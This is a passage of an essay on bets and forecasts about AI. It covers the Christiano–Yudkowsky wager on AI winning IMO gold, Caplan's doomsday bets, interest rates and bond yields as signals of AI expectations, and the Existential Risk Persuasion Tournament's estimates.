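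He gave a longer list of things the bet would not test. He had never worked on automated theorem proving, and the forecast mostly tested his intuition about that field. The field had almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in it, so a sudden advance, like the one in Go, would not contradict his view of crowded industries. The result would also reveal little about deep facts of intelligence, since he thought he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems.

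Christiano returned to the timelines question in 2023, in the comments on *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. He thought olympiad problems were easier than real research but not very far from it. The hardest research problems take people 100 to 1,000 times as long as olympiad problems, and he guessed that the research needed to transform the economy lies in between. He would be surprised if 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power, or equivalent improvements in method, could not close the gap, given a similar effort to collect the right training data. If an AI had won gold in 2023, he would have expected transformative AI well before 2030.

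### July 2025

The first near miss came in 2024, when two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal result. They took two to three days, and experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which hardly any contestant had managed. But it failed to solve problem 3, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

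By May 2025 traders on the Manifold market put the chance of gold at 82%. The price then fell and was 45% shortly before the contest.

The contest took place on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points, the threshold for gold. According to the company's account, which Willison (2025) reproduced in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former olympiad medalists marked each proof and had to agree on the score. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score on the same five problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that their model had also kept to the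 time limit, and that the olympiad's coordinators had marked its work by the standards they apply to students.

### Whether the conditions were met

Before the contest, Christiano posted a list of conditions on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had earned enough points for gold from fully correct answers alone. The AI had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours. It could draft many proofs but had to choose one itself, and a company could not run a hundred separate attempts and report the best. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible. He would also trust that nobody had adjusted the system after seeing the problems, provided the attempt came within a week.

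Both results met the bet's conditions. Each system answered five problems perfectly, so partial credit didn't matter, and both companies announced their results within five days of the contest. DeepMind had given its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints, which the conditions allowed. The Grand Challenge would have required the companies to release their systems before the contest, and neither did, but Yudkowsky had rejected that rule at the outset and Christiano's list left it out.

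The results still had to be taken partly on trust. The olympiad's coordinators confirmed that DeepMind's proofs were correct, but they did not examine the system that wrote them, and OpenAI had not taken part in the official process. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), warned that a team that might miss bronze can reliably win gold after small changes of format, such as giving the students more time, letting them work together, submitting only the best of six answers, or quietly withdrawing if none is good. Tao would not comment on results whose methods the companies had not disclosed in advance. Mowshowitz thought these objections were valid but mattered mainly for comparing models. That seems right for the bet, since it required only one AI to succeed and two companies had reported the same score.

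More than three years after publishing the bet, Yudkowsky and Christiano had still not agreed on exactly what event it covered, though an early result kept this from mattering. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had meant an AI built before the contest. Christiano said he would have given about 10% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year, and that in such a case the two of them "just weren't predicting the same event". If his forecast had been 10%, a gold would have been worth 0.68 bits.

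The Manifold price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market resolved to "yes" once Christiano confirmed the result. Under the agreed scoring, Yudkowsky won one bit. A couple of months earlier, he had written in the market's comments that he expected he and Christiano would work out how the bet had settled from their own points of view, and that he hoped they would write it up.

Under Christiano's rule, problem 6 counted as the hardest in 2025 because it was combinatorics and problem 3 was number theory. Neither model solved it, as his other forecast had led him to expect. He got no credit for this because Yudkowsky had never given a probability to compare with Christiano's 4%. Even if Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano would have gained only 0.06 bits.

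He was also partly right about why gold would be difficult. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, one-off combinatorics problems, and both models failed on a problem of that kind. But he had expected any gold to come from a more traditional theorem prover, probably in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough, and instead language models reached gold in a year that required 35. He had said before the contest that public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years was near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so he did not attribute his low forecast mainly to misjudging olympiad problems.

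### An easy paper with one brutal problem

Epoch AI published *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) three weeks after the contest. Its argument relies on difficulty ratings that Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, assigned on a scale where 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Field | Difficulty | What the two models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved, with a lot of algebra |
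| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved by grinding through it |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved much as people do |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved much as people do |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved much as people do |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the answer |

The 2025 olympiad had five problems rated 25 or below for difficulty and one rated 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated that low, and only two other problems in that time were rated 50. New abilities would have shown on problems rated between 25 and 50, but the exam had none. An earlier version of DeepMind's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The medal showed that the new models' ability was somewhere between "medium" and "brutal", which people who followed the field already knew.

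Epoch AI also looked at the proofs. Anyone can solve Problem 3 by trying the obvious substitutions. Problem 1, the easiest for people, revealed more about the models. A person can see, and explain in a sentence, that removing a line along one side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. The models took paragraphs of algebra to reach the same step, probably because they lack anything like human spatial intuition. Their real advance was in reliability. Each model could submit only one answer per problem, and it produced five proofs without a logical gap, in ordinary language that no program could check automatically.

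It is a good argument, but it has an awkward history. Epoch AI's preview of the contest had given a 5% chance that a language model would either find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6. Both models solved problem 3. Greg Burnham, who wrote the preview, replied that it was an unusually easy problem 3, which more than 15% of contestants had solved, the highest share in ten years. He had a sound reason to think the result meant little, but he gave it after an event he had thought very unlikely had happened. Kahneman and Treisman used to find similar reasons to discount each other's experiments. In Burnham's defence, he had warned before the contest that medals are "a fickle metric" and that everyone would have to look at the particular problems. He also admitted that he had not expected language models to get better at proofs so soon.

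Others thought the medal mattered because of how the companies had won it. OpenAI said it had done very little work specific to the olympiad and had used general methods for training models to reason. If so, the same methods might help with other work whose quality is hard to check. Mowshowitz found the methods' generality more important than the score. The AI critic Gary Marcus replied that nobody outside OpenAI had yet seen direct evidence of it.

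Mathematicians warned against reading too much into the result. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an olympiad gold, he was in no position to help research mathematicians. Daniel Litt said it was obvious that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not clearly on the horizon. Sixteen months later, AI had proved it and settled several other well-known open problems. This doesn't refute Epoch AI's point, since five fairly easy problems could still have been poor evidence of what was coming. But anyone who took "we didn't learn much" as a reason to expect slow progress made a mistake.

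### What the medal bears on

The result mainly shows that AI progressed faster than most forecasters expected. In a series of forecasts that Mowshowitz reproduces, the median date for the first AI gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, and 2026 by July 2024. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's olympiad work, predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30% on a much easier test of high-school competition problems by July 2025, and he thought other people were too optimistic. Christiano underestimated the pace more than Yudkowsky did, and Yudkowsky underestimated it more than the traders on Manifold.

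Christiano's advance statement implied that the medal should move him towards 40% for transformative AI by 2040, though somewhat less far because the hardest problem went unsolved. Mowshowitz observed that many people were by then well above 40% for 2040 and were giving 40% for dates like 2029. Much of the evidence had reached them before the contest, through the 2024 silver medal and the language models that followed it. In the discussion of *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), one person said the headline was no news to anyone paying attention, and another replied that the market had been at about 40%.

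The medal is much harder to interpret as evidence about takeoff speed. Some of the evidence fits Yudkowsky's view. OpenAI's Noam Brown said a small team had pursued an idea few people believed in, and that the result surprised many of the company's own researchers. But a rival reached the same score in the same week by a somewhat different method, as did a smaller company, Harmonic, with formal proofs. That looks more like Christiano's picture of a crowded field in which nobody stays far ahead for long. The reason Christiano had given for updating towards a fast takeoff also applies less well here. He had been thinking of theorem proving as a neglected specialty that a burst of engineering might suddenly transform, but the winning systems came out of the most heavily funded line of research in AI.

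After the gold-medal result, people could even find a smooth trend leading up to it. Wei arranged the tests by how long a problem takes a top human: about 0.1 minutes for grade-school questions, 1 minute for the next test, then 10, and about 100 for the olympiad. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* (2025) makes a similar case from the length of software tasks AI can complete, as measured by the research organization METR. One commenter objected that "was predictable" is suspicious when nobody had made the prediction, and another that a trend in software need not carry over to olympiad problems. Yudkowsky had earlier made the same objection about predictability to graphs of progress in Go. Christiano had said in 2022 that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, so he could hardly claim this one as a success.

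The bet provides almost no evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Christiano's list of updates did not include his probability of an AI takeover, and neither man said how a gold medal would change his estimate of the danger. Raising that probability from Christiano's 22% to 90% would take about five bits of evidence about the danger itself, while Yudkowsky won one bit about school mathematics. Faster progress does leave less time to solve the alignment problem, but how much that matters depends on how hard the problem is, which is what the two men disagreed about in the first place.

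Other people who had thought about the medal in advance drew quite different lessons from it. Mikhail Samin bet in 2023 that gold by 2027 was more than 70% likely, and was also more than 70% confident that AI would kill everyone. A commenter on that year's $500 bet agreed that AI would probably soon become extremely good at mathematics, but expected such systems to be incompetent at most real-world tasks. The commenter wrote that skills that seem to need general intelligence in people often turn out to be separable from it, and that this was "part of why I'm not super doomy".

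## Money wagers and interest rates as tests of beliefs about catastrophe

A cash bet on extinction has the same fault as Christiano's offer to bet on economic growth, because the pessimist can win only when nobody is left to pay. No pessimist should accept such a bet at any odds, so refusing it doesn't show what they believe.

### Paying the pessimist first

The economist Bryan Caplan gets round this by paying at the start. In January 2017 he sent Yudkowsky $100, which Yudkowsky can spend whether or not he is right. Under the published terms (Caplan 2017), Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still walking around on the Earth's surface on that date.

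Paying $100 to receive $200 looks like even odds, but the money is also a 13-year loan. Suppose that if Yudkowsky were sure the world would survive, he would want a return of r a year, after inflation, for waiting for his money. Taking the bet is then better for him than turning it down if his probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is greater than

1 − (1 + r)¹³ ÷ 2

That is 50% if r is zero, 35% if r is 2%, and 17% if r is 4%. It falls to zero at 5.5%, because $100 invested at that rate doubles in 13 years. Caplan called the wager "primarily a bet" that real (after-inflation) interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Someone who normally borrows on a credit card should take Yudkowsky's side even if they don't fear AI at all. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. He would not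 have to, so anyone who can get an ordinary loan at a real rate below 5.5% should prefer it to the bet, however likely catastrophe seems.

Caplan's side of the bet is no easier to interpret. If he wants a 2% annual return, he needs about a 65% chance of being repaid, which requires both that the world survive and that Yudkowsky or his heirs be willing to pay. One commenter suspected that the two were connected, which makes sense because someone who doubts the world will survive until 2030 has little reason to save for then.

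Yudkowsky also had an odd motive for betting, which was to have Caplan, who kept winning his bets, bet on human survival. Yudkowsky himself had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump. He warned that the bet with Caplan did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance" on his part.

Nobody else accepted Caplan's terms until 2026. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) reports that Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 on the same date in 2030 as in Yudkowsky's bet. Repaying double in under four years implies a much higher interest rate than Yudkowsky accepted. If Colbourn also discounts future money by 2% a year, he needs the probability of the world ending before the repayment date to be above about 46% to expect a gain. That is roughly 14% a year, compared with about 3% a year for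 Yudkowsky.

Human survival to 2030 is nearly twice as likely on Caplan's view as on the view of someone who gave catastrophe a 46% chance. Survival would therefore be almost one bit of evidence for Caplan's view, but only against people who expected the end by 2030. A commenter on the first bet thought an AI doomsday was plausible but still expected Caplan to win, because he did not think sufficiently powerful AI would arrive in time.

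Caplan adds that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, as he thinks anyone who took the view seriously would. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly sure of disaster within a few years, but it has little force against most pessimists. The concerned group of 2023 gave a median 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, or about 0.3% a year if the risk is spread evenly. Someone with that view should be willing to pay an interest rate only about 0.3 percentage points higher than someone who sees no danger.

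### Bets on timelines

It is easier to arrange a bet on when AI will reach some level of ability, because both sides expect to be alive to settle it. In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong gave a chance of more than 30% that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 against this view. They listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would be reached:

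- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge
- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of school competition problems
- a score above 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test
- an olympiad gold medal, by Christiano's criteria
- a single training run using $1 billion worth of computing hardware, or more than 10³⁰ operations
- a robot that can reliably wash dishes and put them away at about human speed
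- Tesla cars that drive themselves with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

A taker could choose even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or three-to-one odds in Barnett and Besiroglu's favour with a deadline of 2030. Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the earlier date, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the later one.

Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose the 2030 bet. At those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even, so he and Helm-Burger could both think the milestones would probably be reached and disagree only about whether the chance was above 75%. Another commenter complained that the offer didn't contradict the post it responded to, since a person can think dangerous AI has a 30% chance without being 75% sure that two milestones will be reached. Locking up $1,500 until 2030 to win $500 also earns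 less than 4% a year, so the small number of takers is weak evidence about what people believed.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both more than two years before the first deadline. Barnett blamed much of the loss on the milestones. When a new model did far better on MATH than he had expected, he downloaded the problems and found that many needed only routine calculation. He also learned that the APPS tests could pass incorrect programs. He still thought he had been right about the dishwashing milestone. Over about two years, his median date for AI radically transforming the human condition moved from about 2070 to 2047, a big change that still left him far from the view he had bet against. He expected regulation, wars and other setbacks to delay that transformation even after AI software became impressive.

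He chose test scores because they were "fairly neutral markers between takeoff views". People who expect a sudden takeover and people who expect a long economic boom both expect AI to do well on tests first, so both could accept the bet and its result could not favour either view.

This applies even more strongly to catastrophe. Suppose two people both give a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, but one thinks there is a 1% chance that it would kill everyone and the other thinks 90%. Their probabilities of a catastrophe from such AI are 0.5% and 45%, yet they could agree about every milestone along the way. Barnett bet against fast AI progress in 2022, but bet on it in a wager with Caplan. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan describes that wager, which they made after ChatGPT got a D on his economics exam and which concerns how well an AI will do on his exams by January 2029. Neither of Barnett's bets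 depends on whether AI is dangerous.

A $5,000 bet between Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks and benefits of advanced AI, deliberately groups good and bad outcomes together. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is undecided whether the change will be good or bad. Karnofsky wins if something dramatic enough happens in either direction by the end of 2044. If he wins because of a boom, he will have been right about the size of AI's effects, but pessimists will have no less reason to worry about what comes next.

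A much smaller wager comes closer to testing what divides optimists from pessimists. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him an inflation-adjusted $1,000 if somebody creates an unaligned superintelligence and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should expect to profit if he thinks the chance of both happening is below 1%. A payout would be direct evidence against his view of what such an AI would do. But no payout is possible until a superintelligence exists, and the commenter thought the main uncertainty was whether one ever would.

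### Why riches and ruin should both raise interest rates

Financial markets are far larger than any of these wagers, and people trade in them for reasons other than making a point. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates would be high. They started from a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

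r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how strongly people prefer to keep their consumption steady over time. The term ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, both because they are impatient and because they may not live to see it.

AI that makes people richer raises g. People who expect to be much richer next year have less reason to save now, since an extra dollar will matter less to them then, and many would like to borrow against their future wealth. Less saving and more demand for loans push up the interest rate. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% raises the real rate from 3% to 31%.

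Expecting AI to kill everyone raises ρ, the rate at which people discount the future. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct in a year, and that otherwise your income will stay the same. If you borrow $10 at no interest, you expect to repay only $5 on average. Borrowing stops being attractive only when the lender asks for $20 back, an interest rate of 100%. Lenders with the same fear will ask for that much, because they see only a 50% chance of being alive to enjoy the repayment.

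There is reasonably good evidence that real interest rates rise when people expect faster growth. In data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth. Nobody has comparable data on extinction, so Chow and colleagues relied on studies of individuals. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people invest less in the future when they expect to die sooner, but not that bond traders take the risk of extinction into account.

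Chow and colleagues then put both routes into one model, assuming that transformative AI would either raise growth to 30% a year or kill everyone.

| Chance of transformative AI | Chance that it kills everyone if it comes | Predicted 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 2.8% |
| 10% by 2043 | 15% | 3.3% |
| 20% by 2043 | 15% | 3.9% |
| 45% by 2043 | 0% | 5.8% |
| 45% by 2043 | 15% | 5.9% |
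| 45% by 2043 | 100% | 6.3% |
| 50% by 2032 | 15% | 9.3% |
| 50% by 2027 | 15% | 15.8% |

The interest rate a person predicts depends heavily on their AI timeline and hardly at all on how dangerous they think AI will be. Someone certain that AI will be harmless and someone certain that it will be lethal predict rates only half a percentage point apart. Ten years of 30% growth would make people about 14 times as rich, so an extra dollar would be worth about a fourteenth as much to them. To a saver, that is not very different from being dead and having no use for the dollar. The actual 30-year rate rose by two points during 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central bank policy. Movements of that size would hide a half-point difference.

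The rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors thought transformative AI within ten years was very unlikely. Either such short timelines were wrong or the market was, in which case people who believed in them could profit by borrowing or by betting against government bonds. Christiano had written publicly that he was betting against bonds, or had done so. That bet pays off only if other investors change their minds before the catastrophe, so it fails in Yudkowsky's scenario, where business continues as usual until everyone suddenly dies. Borrowing still works in that scenario because the borrower has already spent the money.

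In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the rate had reached 2.75% by March 2026. This was the highest in 20 to 25 years, he said, but far below where it would be if investors believed what many people in San Francisco believe about AI. He thought monetary policy had probably caused most of the rise since the pandemic. The increase since 2022 happens to be about as large as the model predicts for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, so the rate can be evidence against very short timelines but is little help in judging moderate ones.

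Stock prices may not reliably separate optimists from pessimists. Extinction would make shares worthless and a boom would raise profits, but a boom would also raise interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. Halperin and his colleagues point out that share prices could rise or fall even if AI turns out well.

Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), lists cases where expecting rapid growth would not raise interest rates. If people care only about how their consumption compares with other people's, a boom that lifts everyone gives nobody a reason to save less. If AI keeps producing new things worth buying, money stays valuable however rich people become. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a related objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". In both of Chow and colleagues'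 cases, expecting extinction would still raise interest rates, so a high rate would be evidence for the pessimists, but a low one would no longer count against optimists who expect a boom soon. Fear of a disaster that leaves survivors would lower interest rates, because people save more when they expect hard times.

### Bond yields around model releases

If investors do care about transformative AI, bond yields should move when investors learn something about it. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around the dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released major models. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Much of the fall came in the 10 to 15 trading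 days before a release, when some outsiders may already have had access to the model.

Andrews and Farboodi used changes in the median Metaculus forecast date for general AI to judge whether each release suggested faster or slower progress. The date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17.

Thirty dates is a small sample, and many other things move bond markets, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the result with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. For the releases that shortened forecasts, a change as extreme as the one they found would occur by chance less than 1% of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. A second method, which shifted the whole series of yields in time, gave 3%. With a window of 30 days, the two methods gave 4% and 12%, so the result is fairly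 strong over a few weeks and weaker over a few months. An earlier version of their study, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, also found that yields fell, and they fell around the releases added from 2025 too.

Both routes predict the opposite. If news of faster progress made investors expect a boom or fear extinction, yields should have risen. To explain the fall in the simplest model, the average release would have to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to almost 3 points, so investors would have had to start out thinking the yearly chance was at least that high. That is hard to believe given how low long-term interest rates were in 2022.

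Several economists have tried to explain how good news about AI could lower yields. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca, in whose model growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls nearly to zero. According to Andrews and Farboodi, yields fall because AI moves wealth to people who own risky assets, while those who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and save more. A year earlier, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) used a different model, in which the same expectation raised one-year rates to between 10% and 16%. His two models give opposite results because they differ in who receives the gains.

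In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig suggest that growth makes government debt safer because tax revenue rises much faster than spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. If they are right, the price of insurance against an American default should also have fallen around these releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in it. Another puzzle is that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download, as Björkegren (2025) found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*.

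The movements suggest that investors take large effects from AI seriously, but they don't show whether investors expect those effects to be good. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, an "extreme outcome" can be human extinction or an economy so rich that nobody needs to save. Both make a bond worthless to its owner, so they count as the same event in the model.

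## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its first results

Bond prices reflect expectations of extinction and of a boom together, but researchers can ask people about each separately. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The organizers, who included the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, wanted to learn whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could change each other's minds, and whether people who forecast the next few years well tend to hold a particular view of the risks up to 2100.

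About half the participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts, mostly on AI, biological threats, nuclear war or climate change. In posts co-written with the institute, Rose Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but Bridget Williams gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams's numbers are more likely to be right, because 78 superforecasters answered a survey after the tournament. If there had been only 80, that would be nearly all of them, even though about a fifth had dropped out during the tournament.

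### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

Karger described the tournament's design in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organizers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team looked at other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words.

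Every participant had to estimate the chance that AI, nuclear war and other threats would cause a catastrophe or human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on subjects such as AI test scores and the cost of the largest AI training run.

To encourage good arguments, the organizers let teammates vote on whose comments had been most useful and paid the winners. To encourage accuracy on short-run questions, they set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that rewards people for reporting what they really believe. The best-known example charges a penalty equal to the squared error. Someone who believes an event has probability q, but reports p, should expect a penalty of

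q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term is the same whatever the person reports, so the penalty is smallest when p equals q.

This rule is of little use for questions about extinction, because nobody will collect a bonus in 2100 and the squared penalty hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. Someone who believes the probability is 0.38% but reports 3% raises their expected penalty by only 0.0007, while someone who believes 50% and reports 60% raises it by 0.01. So for long-run questions, the organizers asked people for their own estimates without a reward, then paid them for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say.

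There is some evidence that this second method works. Karger and his colleagues had tried it on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions whose answers they could check. People paid for matching the forecasts of a group of superforecasters were about as accurate as people paid for being right, and both groups did better than people with no incentive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the tournament participants who best predicted other people's answers also gave lower estimates of every risk. Better forecasters may be less worried, but the pattern could also arise because most people probably assume that others think somewhat as they do, which leads to small errors for someone whose own view is near the middle and large errors for someone far above it. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better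 at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. The two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well.

### The estimates

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The figures below are medians. Where a row covers a single threat, the experts are specialists in that threat.

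| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Asteroids or other natural events cause extinction | about 0.004% | 0.004% |
| A catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The two groups agreed about natural disasters, for which forecasters can take a base rate from the geological record. This is evidence that experts don't simply assign high probabilities to anything frightening. The groups disagreed about risks with no such record, and the gap in percentage points was largest for AI.

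The two estimates of extinction from AI differ by a factor of eight in odds, or three bits of evidence. The gap between the skeptics and the concerned group in the later 2023 study was much larger, at 7.7 bits. The tournament grouped people by background, so each group held a range of opinions, whereas the later study chose its participants because they disagreed about AI.

The results depend partly on who counted as an expert. About 500 people applied to take part, many after hearing about the tournament through the organizers' professional networks, and research staff sorted them by their publications and work history. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore reflect involvement in that movement. Selection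 probably affected both groups. Karger suspected that the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to spend months forecasting them, and three superforecasters told him they were staying away because they thought the experts were wrong.

All these numbers are also less certain than their decimal places suggest. Karger's team put the same questions to several hundred members of the public, whose median for extinction from AI was 2%, between the medians of the superforecasters and the experts. The researchers then showed the same people a list of known small probabilities, such as the chance of being killed by lightning, and asked again without giving them any new information about AI. The median fell to one in 30 million, a change in odds of about 19 bits, which is more than six times the gap between the superforecasters and the experts.

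Some of them may just have meant "very unlikely". When the researchers removed the smallest examples from the list, several people chose whatever was now the lowest number. Nobody had tried the experiment on the experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. The effect on them would probably be smaller, because both groups had more practice with probabilities and many of the experts had settled views. But even an effect much smaller than 19 bits could matter, especially if it were larger for one group than the other.

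### Four months of persuasion

In the first round of private forecasts, the median AI expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 because the experts lowered their estimate. The superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts by lowering theirs too. The experts' final estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start.

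Karger did not want to overstate this convergence. It is statistically significant only if the forecasts were independent, and people who spend months in the same discussions do not make independent forecasts. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thought that those who stayed did not change their minds much and that those who left would not have either. If so, some of the fall in the experts' median may be due to who dropped out rather than to experts changing their minds.

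Several participants blamed the format for how little the forecasts changed. In the discussion of the institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the details were forgotten. This participant described the teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another kept wanting to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in more depth. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, found some excellent but compared others to two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. An expert might cite the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates of existential risk, and a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and no evidence at all. Karger said that next time he would ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

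This is a fair criticism of the tournament as a test of persuasion, but it does not explain the disagreement, which was already present in the first stage's private forecasts. The 2023 study also produced very little convergence, even though a smaller group argued only about AI and in much more depth.

### Short-run forecasts of the worried and the unworried

The tournament's organizers ranked participants by their estimates of AI risk and compared the top third's short-run forecasts with the bottom third's, which nobody had been able to do on this scale. If the two groups had expected AI to develop differently, their median forecasts should have differed. Karger said that "you just don't really see much" difference.

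The superforecasters and the AI experts did, however, differ on AI progress. The median superforecaster expected the first olympiad gold medal for an AI in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. For the cost of the largest training run by 2024, the superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $65 million, and Karger expected both to prove too low. The median superforecaster expected the first "advanced AI" in 2060, and the median expert expected it in 2046. To qualify, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game quickly.

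The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters and were also more worried, but their forecasts for the next two or three years were apparently not what made them more worried. When the organizers sorted everyone by worry, most of the difference in short-run forecasts disappeared. Karger said that even among the experts, those who expected training costs to rise quickly and those who did not had similar views about risk.

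Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report the same pattern. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues think this makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will prove them wrong. They argue that the pattern would be odd if participants were carefully weighing faint clues about the future.

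That may be part of it, but someone who gives extinction a one-in-a-million probability has the same freedom. The tournament's data also fit another explanation, that some people sincerely expect, as Yudkowsky does, business as usual until shortly before the end.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. Karger thought this might reflect a general belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. Another possibility is that people who expect AI to help make weapons raise all three estimates for that reason. If Karger is right, we would learn little from short-run questions about AI about why people are worried, because much of their worry comes from that general belief.

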